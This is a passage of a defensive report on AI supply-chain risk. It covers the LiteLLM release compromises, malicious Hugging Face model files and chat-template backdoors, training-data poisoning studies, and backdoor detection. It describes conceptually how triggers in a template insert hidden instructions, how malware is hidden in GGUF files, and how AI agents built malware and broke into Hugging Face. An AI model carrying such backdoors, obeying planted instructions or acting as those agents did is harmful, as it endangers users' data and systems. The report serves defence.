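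An attacker used the key on 10 October, four and a half months later. The agent platform needed a token to submit code changes on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The company had given it the GitHub organisation owner's token instead of a limited one, so the attacker now had an owner's rights over every repository. GitHub issues such a token after the two-factor login, and whoever holds it doesn't face a second check before sensitive actions.

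Over the next eleven days the attacker ran jobs in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker then targeted the repository that controls releases, first proposing a change through normal review that would make it fetch code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked the proposal, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the rules and pushed the change anyway.

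An engineer normally starts each LiteLLM release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office approves it. That approval should have been one more obstacle for the attacker, but that week the company was letting any two engineers start and approve a release so it could publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

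Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule even if it hadn't been relaxed. He thinks the attacker used separate tokens to leave a less conspicuous trail in the logs. If so, relaxing the rule made the attack less noticeable but wasn't necessary for it. An approval device gives little protection if an account owner can remotely cancel the requirement to use it.

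The table combines times from Wang, the Korean post and Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026).

| 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the release |
| 13:23 | The PyPI release is frozen, after 1 hour 44 minutes |
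| 14:20 | Staff remove the Docker images, after waking the people with access to that registry |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they open |

Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 470 a minute, compared with 780 a minute in March. Perhaps more users had stopped installing the newest version automatically, but the time of day and the counting method may also explain the difference. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

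### Testing the controls against both attacks

Software projects and their users have several standard defences against malicious releases. The table shows how well each would have worked if it had been in place at the time.

| Control | What it does | March | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Installs only an exact version, ideally with a recorded checksum | Works for anyone pinned to an earlier version | Works for anyone pinned to an earlier version |
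| Cooldown | Refuses any release younger than a set number of days | Works | Works |
| Package signing | Publisher signs each file with a private key; users check it with the matching public key | Works if the attackers can't reach the private key | Fails, because the pipeline signed the malware |
| Trusted publishing | PyPI accepts uploads from one named release workflow, which gets a short-lived token | Removes the stored PyPI password that the attackers stole | Fails, because the upload came from the named workflow |
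| SLSA build provenance | Attaches a signed record of where and how a file was built | Works if users reject files without the record | Fails unless someone also examines the source |

The "works" entries for March depend on how the pipeline was set up. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key in the same shared environment as its passwords, the malicious Trivy could have read the key too. Trusted publishing leaves no lasting password to steal, but malware running in the same job as the upload could use the short-lived token before it expires. LiteLLM therefore also needed to run its scanner and its publishing step in separate environments.

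SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for making software builds traceable, and its build provenance is one kind of attestation. LiteLLM adopted it after March so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". The malicious release of 21 October, version 1.107.0, came from LiteLLM's own pipeline, so users who checked its origin would have got a correct answer and still installed malware. A valid signature proves which pipeline produced a file, but not that the person in control of the pipeline was honest or even an employee.

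Comparing the release with the public source code would have worked better. Singh did this and found that the version label in the repository pointed to code whose version number was 1.108.0. The package matched a later state of the code, plus five edited files and a folder that appears nowhere in the public repository. But four of the five edits also occur in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. An automatic comparison would have flagged those too, and people ignore warnings that appear on every release. For the comparison to be useful, a project would first have to make its normal releases match its source exactly.

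Pinning protected people in March. LangWatch, a company whose products include LiteLLM, escaped because it uses lock files, which record the exact version of every library. PyPI adds that a lock file must include checksums, since a version number alone doesn't identify the file's contents. LiteLLM's official Docker image was also safe in March because its builders had pinned its libraries. In October the official image was malicious, and anyone who requested "latest" or "main-stable" received it. Using those labels doesn't pin a version, because they move to a new image with each release.

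However, pinning can leave users on a version with a known flaw. In March, LiteLLM advised affected users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once LiteLLM had verified one. A month later, it disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checks keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Users who pinned 1.82.6 and never updated the pin avoided the malware but still had this flaw. Pinning also doesn't protect someone who updates during the attack.

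A cooldown deals with that last case. PyPI gives three days as an example, and the bank waits a week; even one day would have been enough for both attacks. If everyone waited, some malware could take longer to discover, since crashes on users' machines exposed the March release, but security researchers also scan new packages without waiting for victims. The harder problem is that a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for these by default, and the bank makes the same exception.

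The bank can now roughly estimate how its update routine affects its risk. Suppose a build server had installed the newest LiteLLM once a day in 2026, at a random time. The March release was on PyPI for 152 minutes and the October release for 104, so the chance of installing at least one was about 17%. With monthly updates it was about 0.6%, and if the server waited a week after each release before installing it, the chance was zero. The bank calculated earlier that the gateway becomes a bigger risk than outages once the chance of compromise reaches 2.4% a year. These figures describe one product in a bad year, in hindsight, and shouldn't serve as a forecast, but in this case changing the update routine alone moves the risk from above 2.4% to below it.

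The bank should also restrict where the gateway's server can send data. Both attacks sent stolen secrets to outside domains with LiteLLM's name in them. The gateway needs to reach its model provider and a few internal systems, and a firewall that allows only those would have blocked both transfers. Staff can test the firewall by trying to reach an unapproved address from the server. A future attacker could send the data through an approved service, so this is a second line of defence.

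### What LiteLLM changed

After the March compromise, LiteLLM replaced the exposed passwords, paused releases and rebuilt its pipeline. The new pipeline ran tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments, and produced its first release, 1.83.0, on 30 March. The company adopted trusted publishing, began signing its Docker images and added build provenance. It also hired outside investigators and auditors, and set up a working group to build threat models and audit the build process.

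These repairs were sensible, and the release system's approval rules did block the attacker's first attempt in October. But the repairs were designed to stop a bad component inside the pipeline or a stolen publishing password outside it. The October attacker had an owner's authority over the pipeline, gained through an experimental tool that wasn't part of the release process. A threat model limited to the pipeline would have left that tool out, whereas the bank's ranking by reach would have put it first because it held the most powerful token in the company.

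LiteLLM's response in October was broader. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. It also began to revoke every token for its internal systems and suppliers' platforms, whether or not it thought the attacker had seen them. On 23 October it replaced its image-signing key. In mid-November it switched from stored signing keys to "keyless" signing, in which the release workflow gets a short-lived certificate in its own name.

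Keyless signing leaves no long-term key to steal, but it wouldn't have stopped the October attack. The December verification instructions in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) ask users to confirm that an image came from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. An image released by an attacker who controlled that repository, as the October attacker did, would pass this check. Protecting against such an attack requires tighter control over who can change the workflow, and alerts when someone switches off its rules.

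On 2 November LiteLLM also announced a new release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version. This may help security more than it seems to, because the company had relaxed the device rule to get releases out faster, and fewer urgent releases would reduce the pressure to relax it again. The security firm Trail of Bits has also reviewed the code, and LiteLLM began publishing the resulting fixes in late November.

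On 27 October LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry for fixes to the most severe vulnerabilities. The company said attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into an attack on users who haven't yet updated. It still publishes every fix, but organisations with access to the registry get the severe ones first. Everyone else stays vulnerable for longer, while more people know about the flaw. This strengthens the case for the bank to exempt urgent fixes from the week's wait, as long as someone reads the advisory and checks the release before installing it.

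The simplest lesson from October is to check that leaked keys have actually been revoked. LiteLLM had found the leak and knew which keys to revoke, but its process didn't ensure that the last one was revoked. The bank can require staff to try a leaked key after revoking it, and to close the incident only when the service rejects the key.

### The package LiteLLM never installed

LiteLLM avoided another attack between these two. On 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, a library for calling Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM's users had reason to worry because it also sends requests to those models.

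LiteLLM explained that it was unaffected because it had never installed mistralai. It calls every provider through the same general-purpose web library, and the malware ran only when a program loaded mistralai. LiteLLM's users had no passwords to change unless they had installed the package separately. The drawback of this design is that LiteLLM's developers have to keep up with each provider's quirks themselves, and some of the gateway's ordinary bugs have come from getting these wrong.

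The bank could apply the same reasoning to the gateway. The bank uses one hosted model and one fallback, and its developers could write the code that switches between them. They would have to maintain that code and replace the gateway's logging and spending controls, but the bank would no longer depend on the gateway's maintainers or the libraries they choose. A company that uses a dozen providers would probably keep the gateway.

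## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Attackers hid code in the LiteLLM library, and they could also hide it in a model from outside, such as the bank's fallback model. A model from Hugging Face, the largest public site for open-weight models, usually comes with small programs, and some file formats can run code when someone opens them. Staff could easily overlook this because they expect code in a library but may think of a model as data, since it is mostly a very large file of numbers.

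### What a download contains besides weights

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk, and many older models use it for their weights. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and these can include starting any program on the machine, so opening the file may be enough to run an attacker's code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has accepted only plain weights from pickle files by default.

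Some models have a design that the standard loading libraries don't recognise, so their publishers add Python files to the repository (the online folder that holds the model). A configuration file points the loader to this code. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run it only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. Turning it on gives the model's publisher as much power over the machine as the author of any installed library has.

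The chat template is also a program, usually written in a small language, Jinja2, and it runs every time someone sends the model a message. A malicious template can try to break out of that language and run commands on the server. This fails if the server runs templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that isolates them from the rest of the machine. But a sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding a sentence to the prompt, because templates normally add text to prompts.

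The fourth hiding place is specific to GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on ordinary computers that packs weights, settings and chat template into one file. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the start of the file lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and that the loader ignores anything after the last block. An attacker can append a whole program there without changing how the model behaves. The program can't start by itself, so the attacker also needs a way to extract and run it.

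The safetensors format closes the first and last of these routes. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a list describing them, so opening it runs no code, and the loader rejects the file unless the listed numbers fill it exactly. Safetensors doesn't protect against a malicious chat template or custom code, which are in separate files. It also doesn't detect malicious weights. A model may have learned a backdoor in training, and EvilModel, a 2021 study, hid malware in the last binary digits of the weights. It is therefore worth having a rule that the bank accepts only safetensors, but someone still has to read the chat template.

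### Chat-template backdoors in 18 models

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how much harm an attacker can do by changing only a model's chat template. In their scenario, the attacker downloads a genuine GGUF model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and uploads the result as a convenient copy. The new lines search the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if it is present, insert a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt, above the operator's instructions. Otherwise the prompt is identical to the one a clean template would produce.

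The researchers ran 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, under four conditions: a clean or an altered template, each with and without the trigger phrase. This separated the effect of the template from that of the phrase. Each model answered 500 factual questions per condition, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Accuracy averaged 90% with the clean template. It changed by about two percentage points when only the phrase or only the altered template was present, and fell to 15% with both. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model gave the correct answer, the priesthood, with the clean template, but gave an equally plausible wrong answer, medicine, when the altered template was triggered.

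A second hidden instruction told the models to include a web address of the attacker's choice. They did so about 90% of the time when the link was visible, 81% when it was concealed in the page's code and 67% when it was encoded. No model included the address in the other three conditions.

Three of the models also ran on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and the attack's success rate changed by less than 5% on average. Every engine applies the template before the model receives the prompt, so switching inference servers wouldn't make the bank any safer.

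The backdoor also worked on agents. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on tool-using models, three models carried out the attacker's task in 19% to 69% of triggered runs and less than 1% of untriggered runs. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate, mostly because it ran out of tokens while reasoning or focused on the user's task. Fogel and colleagues found no sign that it was refusing. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent a customer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and still completed the purchase.

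Most defences against prompt injection made little difference because they mark documents and tool results as untrusted, while the template's text appears where the operator's instructions go. One defence reduced an attack success rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

The researchers added the trigger phrases to the prompts, so the figures measure the effect of a trigger, not how often real users would type one. An attacker who chooses a common phrase reaches more victims, but the phrase is also more likely to come up in the buyer's tests. The bank's daily test questions should therefore use customers' ordinary wording, including polite additions such as a request to be precise.

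Fogel and colleagues uploaded several backdoored models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The completed security scan they show for one of these models has no warnings. The site's scanners check for known malware and unsafe files, and they treat templates as harmless text. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither promised a fix.

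The researchers suggest comparing a downloaded template with the one the model's original maker published, since added lines would stand out. They doubt that this works across a whole site, because companies often have good reasons to customise templates and each change would raise an alarm. The bank has only one fallback model, so a person can read every difference. Manual review may also be manageable for Hugging Face, which in April 2026 had over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, and would then need to read only new ones. Each review may take longer than that, because attackers can disguise the added logic.

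### Two campaigns in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 had GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

An account named Mir2k published two malicious models, both "uncensored" versions of popular models, with 1,946 downloads between them. Each file had a Windows program after the last block of weights that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created the repositories on 22 November with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new ones make the model open every answer with a command for the user to run, which unpacks and starts the hidden program. Antivirus software and pickle scanners raised no alert. In one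 model the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that such tools recognise.

The other account, timdedid, published three models with 482 downloads. They work much like Fogel and colleagues' backdoors. When a message contains two everyday words, the template adds a fake instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title counts downloads, not people, as with LiteLLM. A person who downloaded and used one of these models became a victim only if someone ran the printed command or had given an agent access to the computer's command line. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November don't print the command.

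Attackers can also fake download counts. The news site Claw Times reports on a fake OpenAI repository with 244,000 downloads, which the security firm HiddenLayer thinks may have been inflated. Most of the 667 accounts that "liked" the repository also appeared to be automatically generated. A developer who chooses the most popular copy of a model may therefore be relying on numbers that the attacker produced.

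The bank's internal store would have kept out the new Mir2k templates, because their checksums wouldn't match the recorded ones. But if staff had approved a copy on 23 November, they would have stored the hidden program too. Applying the bank's one-week wait to models as well as packages would have prevented this, since Düzgün's report came out five days after the repositories appeared. The bank can also compare a GGUF file's length with the end point given in its header. This check doesn't depend on anyone else finding the problem first.

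ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a separate attack that the security company JFrog discovered that month. On 24 November, an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published a fake version of a Llama model. Instead of weights, it contained software for stealing passwords and keys. The attack could work through pickle files, custom code or a chat template that tried to escape its sandbox. Current default settings block all three, but a server that runs templates without a sandbox would still be vulnerable.

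Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine as a test and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second malicious model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog knows of no real victim.

The malware sent what it stole to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A firewall like the one the bank set up for its gateway would have let this upload through from any server permitted to contact Hugging Face. The bank should download models on only one machine, which should hold no customer data or important keys, and should block uploads from that machine.

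### A safeguard that failed, and names that change hands

Leaving trust_remote_code off doesn't always stop a repository from running its own code. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, describes flaws that got around this protection in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which has about seven million downloads a month. The security firm Zafran traced the flaws to one design mistake, checking for custom code at one point and loading it at another. In one case the check missed a file that the loader would run. In another, an attacker could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the loading.

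Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face fixed the known variants on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code. One variant skipped the check whenever the model came from a local copy, which matters to companies that, like the bank, copy models to an internal store and then treat them as safe. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models. The bank can protect itself against the next such flaw by removing all Python files from the models it stores. A model that doesn't work without them needs a full code review.

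Programs usually request a model by account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account and someone else registers its name, existing programs will fetch whatever the new owner uploads. In OWASP's WizardLM scenario, an attacker likewise exploits users' trust by reusing a removed model's name. As with packages, the remedy is to request an exact revision and check it against a recorded checksum, which a replacement file won't match.

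### Where flagged models end up

Warnings about a model often don't reach the people who use it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security firm Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 (22%) named in public code, across 5,040 GitHub repositories. Developers had also built 419 models on top of flagged ones, and 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face used at least one flagged model.

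One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads. It appears in 449 code repositories and has 24 fine-tuned descendants, of which only four had switched to safetensors. To see how developers load flagged models, the researchers searched 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns. None of these patterns included a check of where the model came from, and some developers turned on trust_remote_code in the same line that loaded the model.

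These numbers overstate the danger. Protect AI flags files that could run code or contain suspicious operations, and many of their publishers probably meant no harm. Hugging Face made the most referenced flagged model for software tests. A reference to a model in a program also doesn't prove that anyone loaded the unsafe file. The study is stronger evidence that developers rarely act on warnings.

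### Why most alarms would be false

If a scanner caught every malicious GGUF model and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, running it on the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files would raise about 226 false alarms and five true ones. About 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag at most one in about 45,000 clean repositories.

Düzgün found five malicious models, but the true number could well be higher. The scan took place after Hugging Face had disabled the repositories JFrog found, and inspecting templates and leftover bytes can't reveal a backdoor in the weights. Even if there were 50 malicious models and the scanner caught them all, only 18% of its alarms would be correct.

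A team at Hugging Face could review 231 alarms by hand. Showing them all to users as automatic warnings would be a mistake, because users would soon learn that nearly all the warnings are wrong.

The same scanner is good enough for the bank. If the bank brings in 20 model files a year, it can expect a false alarm about once in 50 years. An alarm would still probably be false, but checking the file or choosing another model is a minor inconvenience compared with running malware next to customers' data.

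### Signatures, bills of materials and admission checks

A publisher can sign a model as it would a software package, but in either case a valid signature doesn't mean that the contents are safe, as LiteLLM's October release showed for packages.

An AI bill of materials lists a system's models, datasets and libraries, with versions and preferably checksums. It isn't proof by itself, because its accuracy depends on whoever wrote it. It is most useful after a discovery like Düzgün's, when a company needs to know within minutes whether any of its systems uses one of the five models.

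In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose an admission check that combines the other two measures to decide whether a component may enter a company's systems. The publisher supplies signed statements about the training data, the code, the file format and any custom code, each tied to the checksum of the exact file. The check verifies these statements, refuses unsafe formats and scans the contents. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. In their example, an unsigned model arrives in a format that can run code, and the check quarantines it until someone converts it or supplies the missing evidence. The design is still a proposal with a test plan, and Tan and colleagues accept that it can't reliably detect backdoors in the weights.

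None of the three seems to be common yet. Fogel and colleagues report that people share GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were made. Evidence on bills of materials is indirect, but few of the applications that Ma and colleagues examined named their datasets, which is basic information for such a list. A company can still build a simple admission check without waiting for publishers, because it doesn't need a signature to refuse pickle files or read a template.

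The table assumes that a company uses each measure properly and that its admission check covers the specific weakness.

| Attack | Signature | AI bill of materials | Admission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k: program at the end of the file, template changed later | Fails, since Mir2k could sign its own files | Only helps find copies afterwards | Works if it measures the file and repeats the checks after every change |
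| timdedid: template that gives orders to agents | Fails for the same reason | Only helps find copies afterwards | Works if someone reads the template |
| Fake Llama model found by JFrog | Works if the company insists on the real maker's signature | Only helps find copies afterwards | Works by refusing pickle files and custom code |
| Altered copy of a genuine model (Fogel and colleagues) | Works if the company insists on the real maker's signature | Names the original, so staff know which template to compare | Works if it compares the templates |
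| Flaws in diffusers | Fails if the attacker signs the repository | Shows which systems have the old version | Works if it removes all Python files |
| Reused account name | Works, since the new owner lacks the old key | Works if the loader enforces the listed checksum | Works for the same reason |
| Backdoor in the weights | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails |

Signatures would not have stopped Mir2k and timdedid, because neither impersonated anyone. The admission check does best partly because the table was drawn up after the attacks. Before November, few companies would have thought to measure the unread data at the end of a GGUF file.

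Requiring the maker's signature is also difficult, because makers usually publish full-size weights and volunteers produce most of the compressed GGUF copies that people run. The bank can avoid relying on volunteers by downloading the maker's safetensors files and converting them itself. It can also configure the model server to use a staff-reviewed template instead of the one in the file. To test the admission check, staff submit three harmless fakes (a pickle file, a GGUF file with extra bytes and a template with one added sentence) and confirm that it rejects each one.

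### The July 2026 break-in

All these measures still leave most companies dependent on one site, and in July 2026 an AI agent from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face's own systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets apparently related to its test. The agent also reached an internal database, a store of 136 keys and a few source-code repositories, and gained permission to change some of the repositories, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised changes. Its published packages and container images also matched their expected checksums, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports. Hugging Face's *Security incident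 disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models. Outside specialists assisted the company, but none had published findings by mid-August. The bank doesn't have to rely on Hugging Face's word, because it recorded its model's checksums before July. If a fresh download of the same revision still matches them, nobody has altered those files since.

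## Poisoned training data and backdoors in model weights

A checksum is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's bytes. If the checksum of the bank's fallback model matches the one staff recorded, nobody has altered the model since then. But the model may have learned a backdoor before the publisher signed the weights, and the checksum would still match.

A record of how the publisher trained the model gives limited protection against poisoned data. The signed statements that Tan and colleagues propose can all be accurate even when the dataset they list contains poisoned pages. A customer who retrained the model from the same data and scripts would probably reproduce the backdoor. The record becomes useful once someone finds the poison, because it shows which other models were trained on that dataset.

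### Who can insert data at each stage

Developers collect web pages, filter out the junk and pretrain a model on what remains. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and on preference data, which shows which of two answers people preferred. Many also use distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers. Some of the checks in the table come from the survey by Hashemi Natanzi and Tang.

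| Stage | Who could insert or alter data | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Web collection | Anyone who can post a comment, edit a wiki or buy an expired web address | Preferring trusted sites; recording a checksum of each page |
| Filtering | Staff who write the rules; outsiders can test their text against public filters | Review of rule changes; reading samples of what gets through |
| Pretraining | Anyone with write access to the stored dataset | Signed datasets and restricted access |
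| Fine-tuning | Contractors, publishers of free datasets, customers whose messages the developer reuses | Audits, limits per contributor, tests before and after |
| Preference data | Paid raters and users who score answers | Several raters per answer; private test questions |
| Distillation | Whoever runs the other model, or poisoned it earlier | Tests of the finished model |

Outsiders have the most access at the first stage, and that access can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned web images. Whether that is enough depends on how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model.

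### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this question up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They trained half of the models, including all those with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb that came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They trained the other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on half or twice the usual amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of data volume.

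The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the successful attacks caused rises of more than 200.

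The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the damage to both was similar.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

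### Why a fixed number matters

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For documents of this length, the attacker would have to write about 7,000 for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. Under that assumption, a threat model could treat the growth of training sets as a defence. If the number of documents needed is fixed, growth helps the attacker, because the developer collects text from more places and the same 250 documents are still enough.

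Filters also protect less than their success rates suggest. To get 250 poisoned pages past a filter that removes 99% of them, an attacker must produce 25,000, but software can generate that many with modest effort.

The bank has the same problem with its support tickets, because five years of genuine tickets won't weaken the effect of the false ones. The bank admits at most five tickets per customer, so an attacker who needed 250 would need 50 accounts, which a fraud gang could plausibly open or buy. Poisoning the bank's adapter may take more or fewer than 250 tickets. Staff can lower the limit to one ticket per customer and search for odd phrases that recur across many accounts. The search would find a rare trigger but would probably miss one made of everyday words.

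The experiment has important limits. Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to notice, and Anthropic points out that earlier work found it harder to plant more dangerous behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and commercial models can be far larger. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

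### What researchers found in 2026

An attacker first has to get poisoned documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comments under web articles. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid touching real sites, they replaced comments in the archived copies with their own text, then ran the pages through extraction and filtering software that developers use. Extraction kept 72% of the inserted comments, and filtering kept 5.5% of those.

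Overall, a comment aimed at a random page had a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments in. Most attempts fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skipped such pages would need to try only about 6,300. But these comments averaged 38 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

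Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, such as one carmaker being better than another. The 250-document experiment used gibberish, so its attack may be one of the easier ones to stop.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful behaviour would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request. For 92.7% of prompts with the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent tried to download and run an attacker's program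 in at least one of 32 attempts. Without the trigger it almost never did so, and its scores on ordinary tests were normal.

This partly answers the survival question, but the strong result took about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack. With 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents mattered. *SilentCall* (2026), which plants hidden tool calls in open-weight agents, again found that the number matters. Its agents gave the user the same reply with or without the trigger, so reading the replies wouldn't reveal the attack.

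The two pretraining studies found different effects of model size. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models (13.1% at the smallest size, 51.9% at the middle one). In Graf and colleagues' tests, which measured a general preference for one brand over another with no trigger, clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. Ordinary fine-tuning may correct a general preference but leave a backdoor intact because its trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data. Neither study used a model near commercial size.

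Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can catch everything and recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting its permissions. The bank's short-lived ticket key already limits a backdoored model's permissions.

### How well detection works

The most practical scanner so far is Microsoft's, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026). It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it continue in 510 different ways. The output often contains poisoned examples, including their triggers. The scanner then collects recurring phrases, ranks them by how they affect the model's internal calculations, and checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's answers.

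The detection method caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce one fixed reply and five of six backdoored to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected 83% of the Llama models in the first group, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two older methods. BAIT works only if the attacker wants one fixed output, and ICLScan requires the defender to know the hidden behaviour in advance.

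The Microsoft scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase. It works without being given the phrase, but its last step requires a way to score bad behaviour. The researchers wrote one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that misstates the bank's dispute deadline would require a third. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters. Only 13 of them were clean, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The bank could tolerate that rate for its 20 model files a year, but a site the size of Hugging Face could not.

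Another method examines the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model with its original and looks for words that the changed weights react to unusually strongly. The tester needs a trusted original and about five clean fine-tuned versions for comparison. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for how much training had changed each model.

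An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by training the model to hide the signal, without weakening the backdoor. But that requires control of the training, which someone who files false support tickets doesn't have, so the method might suit the bank's adapter better than a model from a stranger. It still needs testing on adapters and on larger models, since the two main test models had fewer than 400 million parameters. It also can't find a backdoor in the original model, because the comparison cancels out whatever both versions share.

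Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the findings of a US intelligence research programme in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Weight analysis worked best on small models and degraded badly on large ones. Searching for the trigger worked better but took far more computing power. They call LLMs an unsolved problem, and say that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely. They also found "natural" backdoors, shortcuts that a model learns by accident and that an attacker can exploit like planted ones, so a scanner may find a working trigger that nobody put there.

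### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

If tests can't rule out a backdoor, a buyer may want to judge the developer instead. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It compares the models with equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and later required a $5 billion programme to replace. The report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

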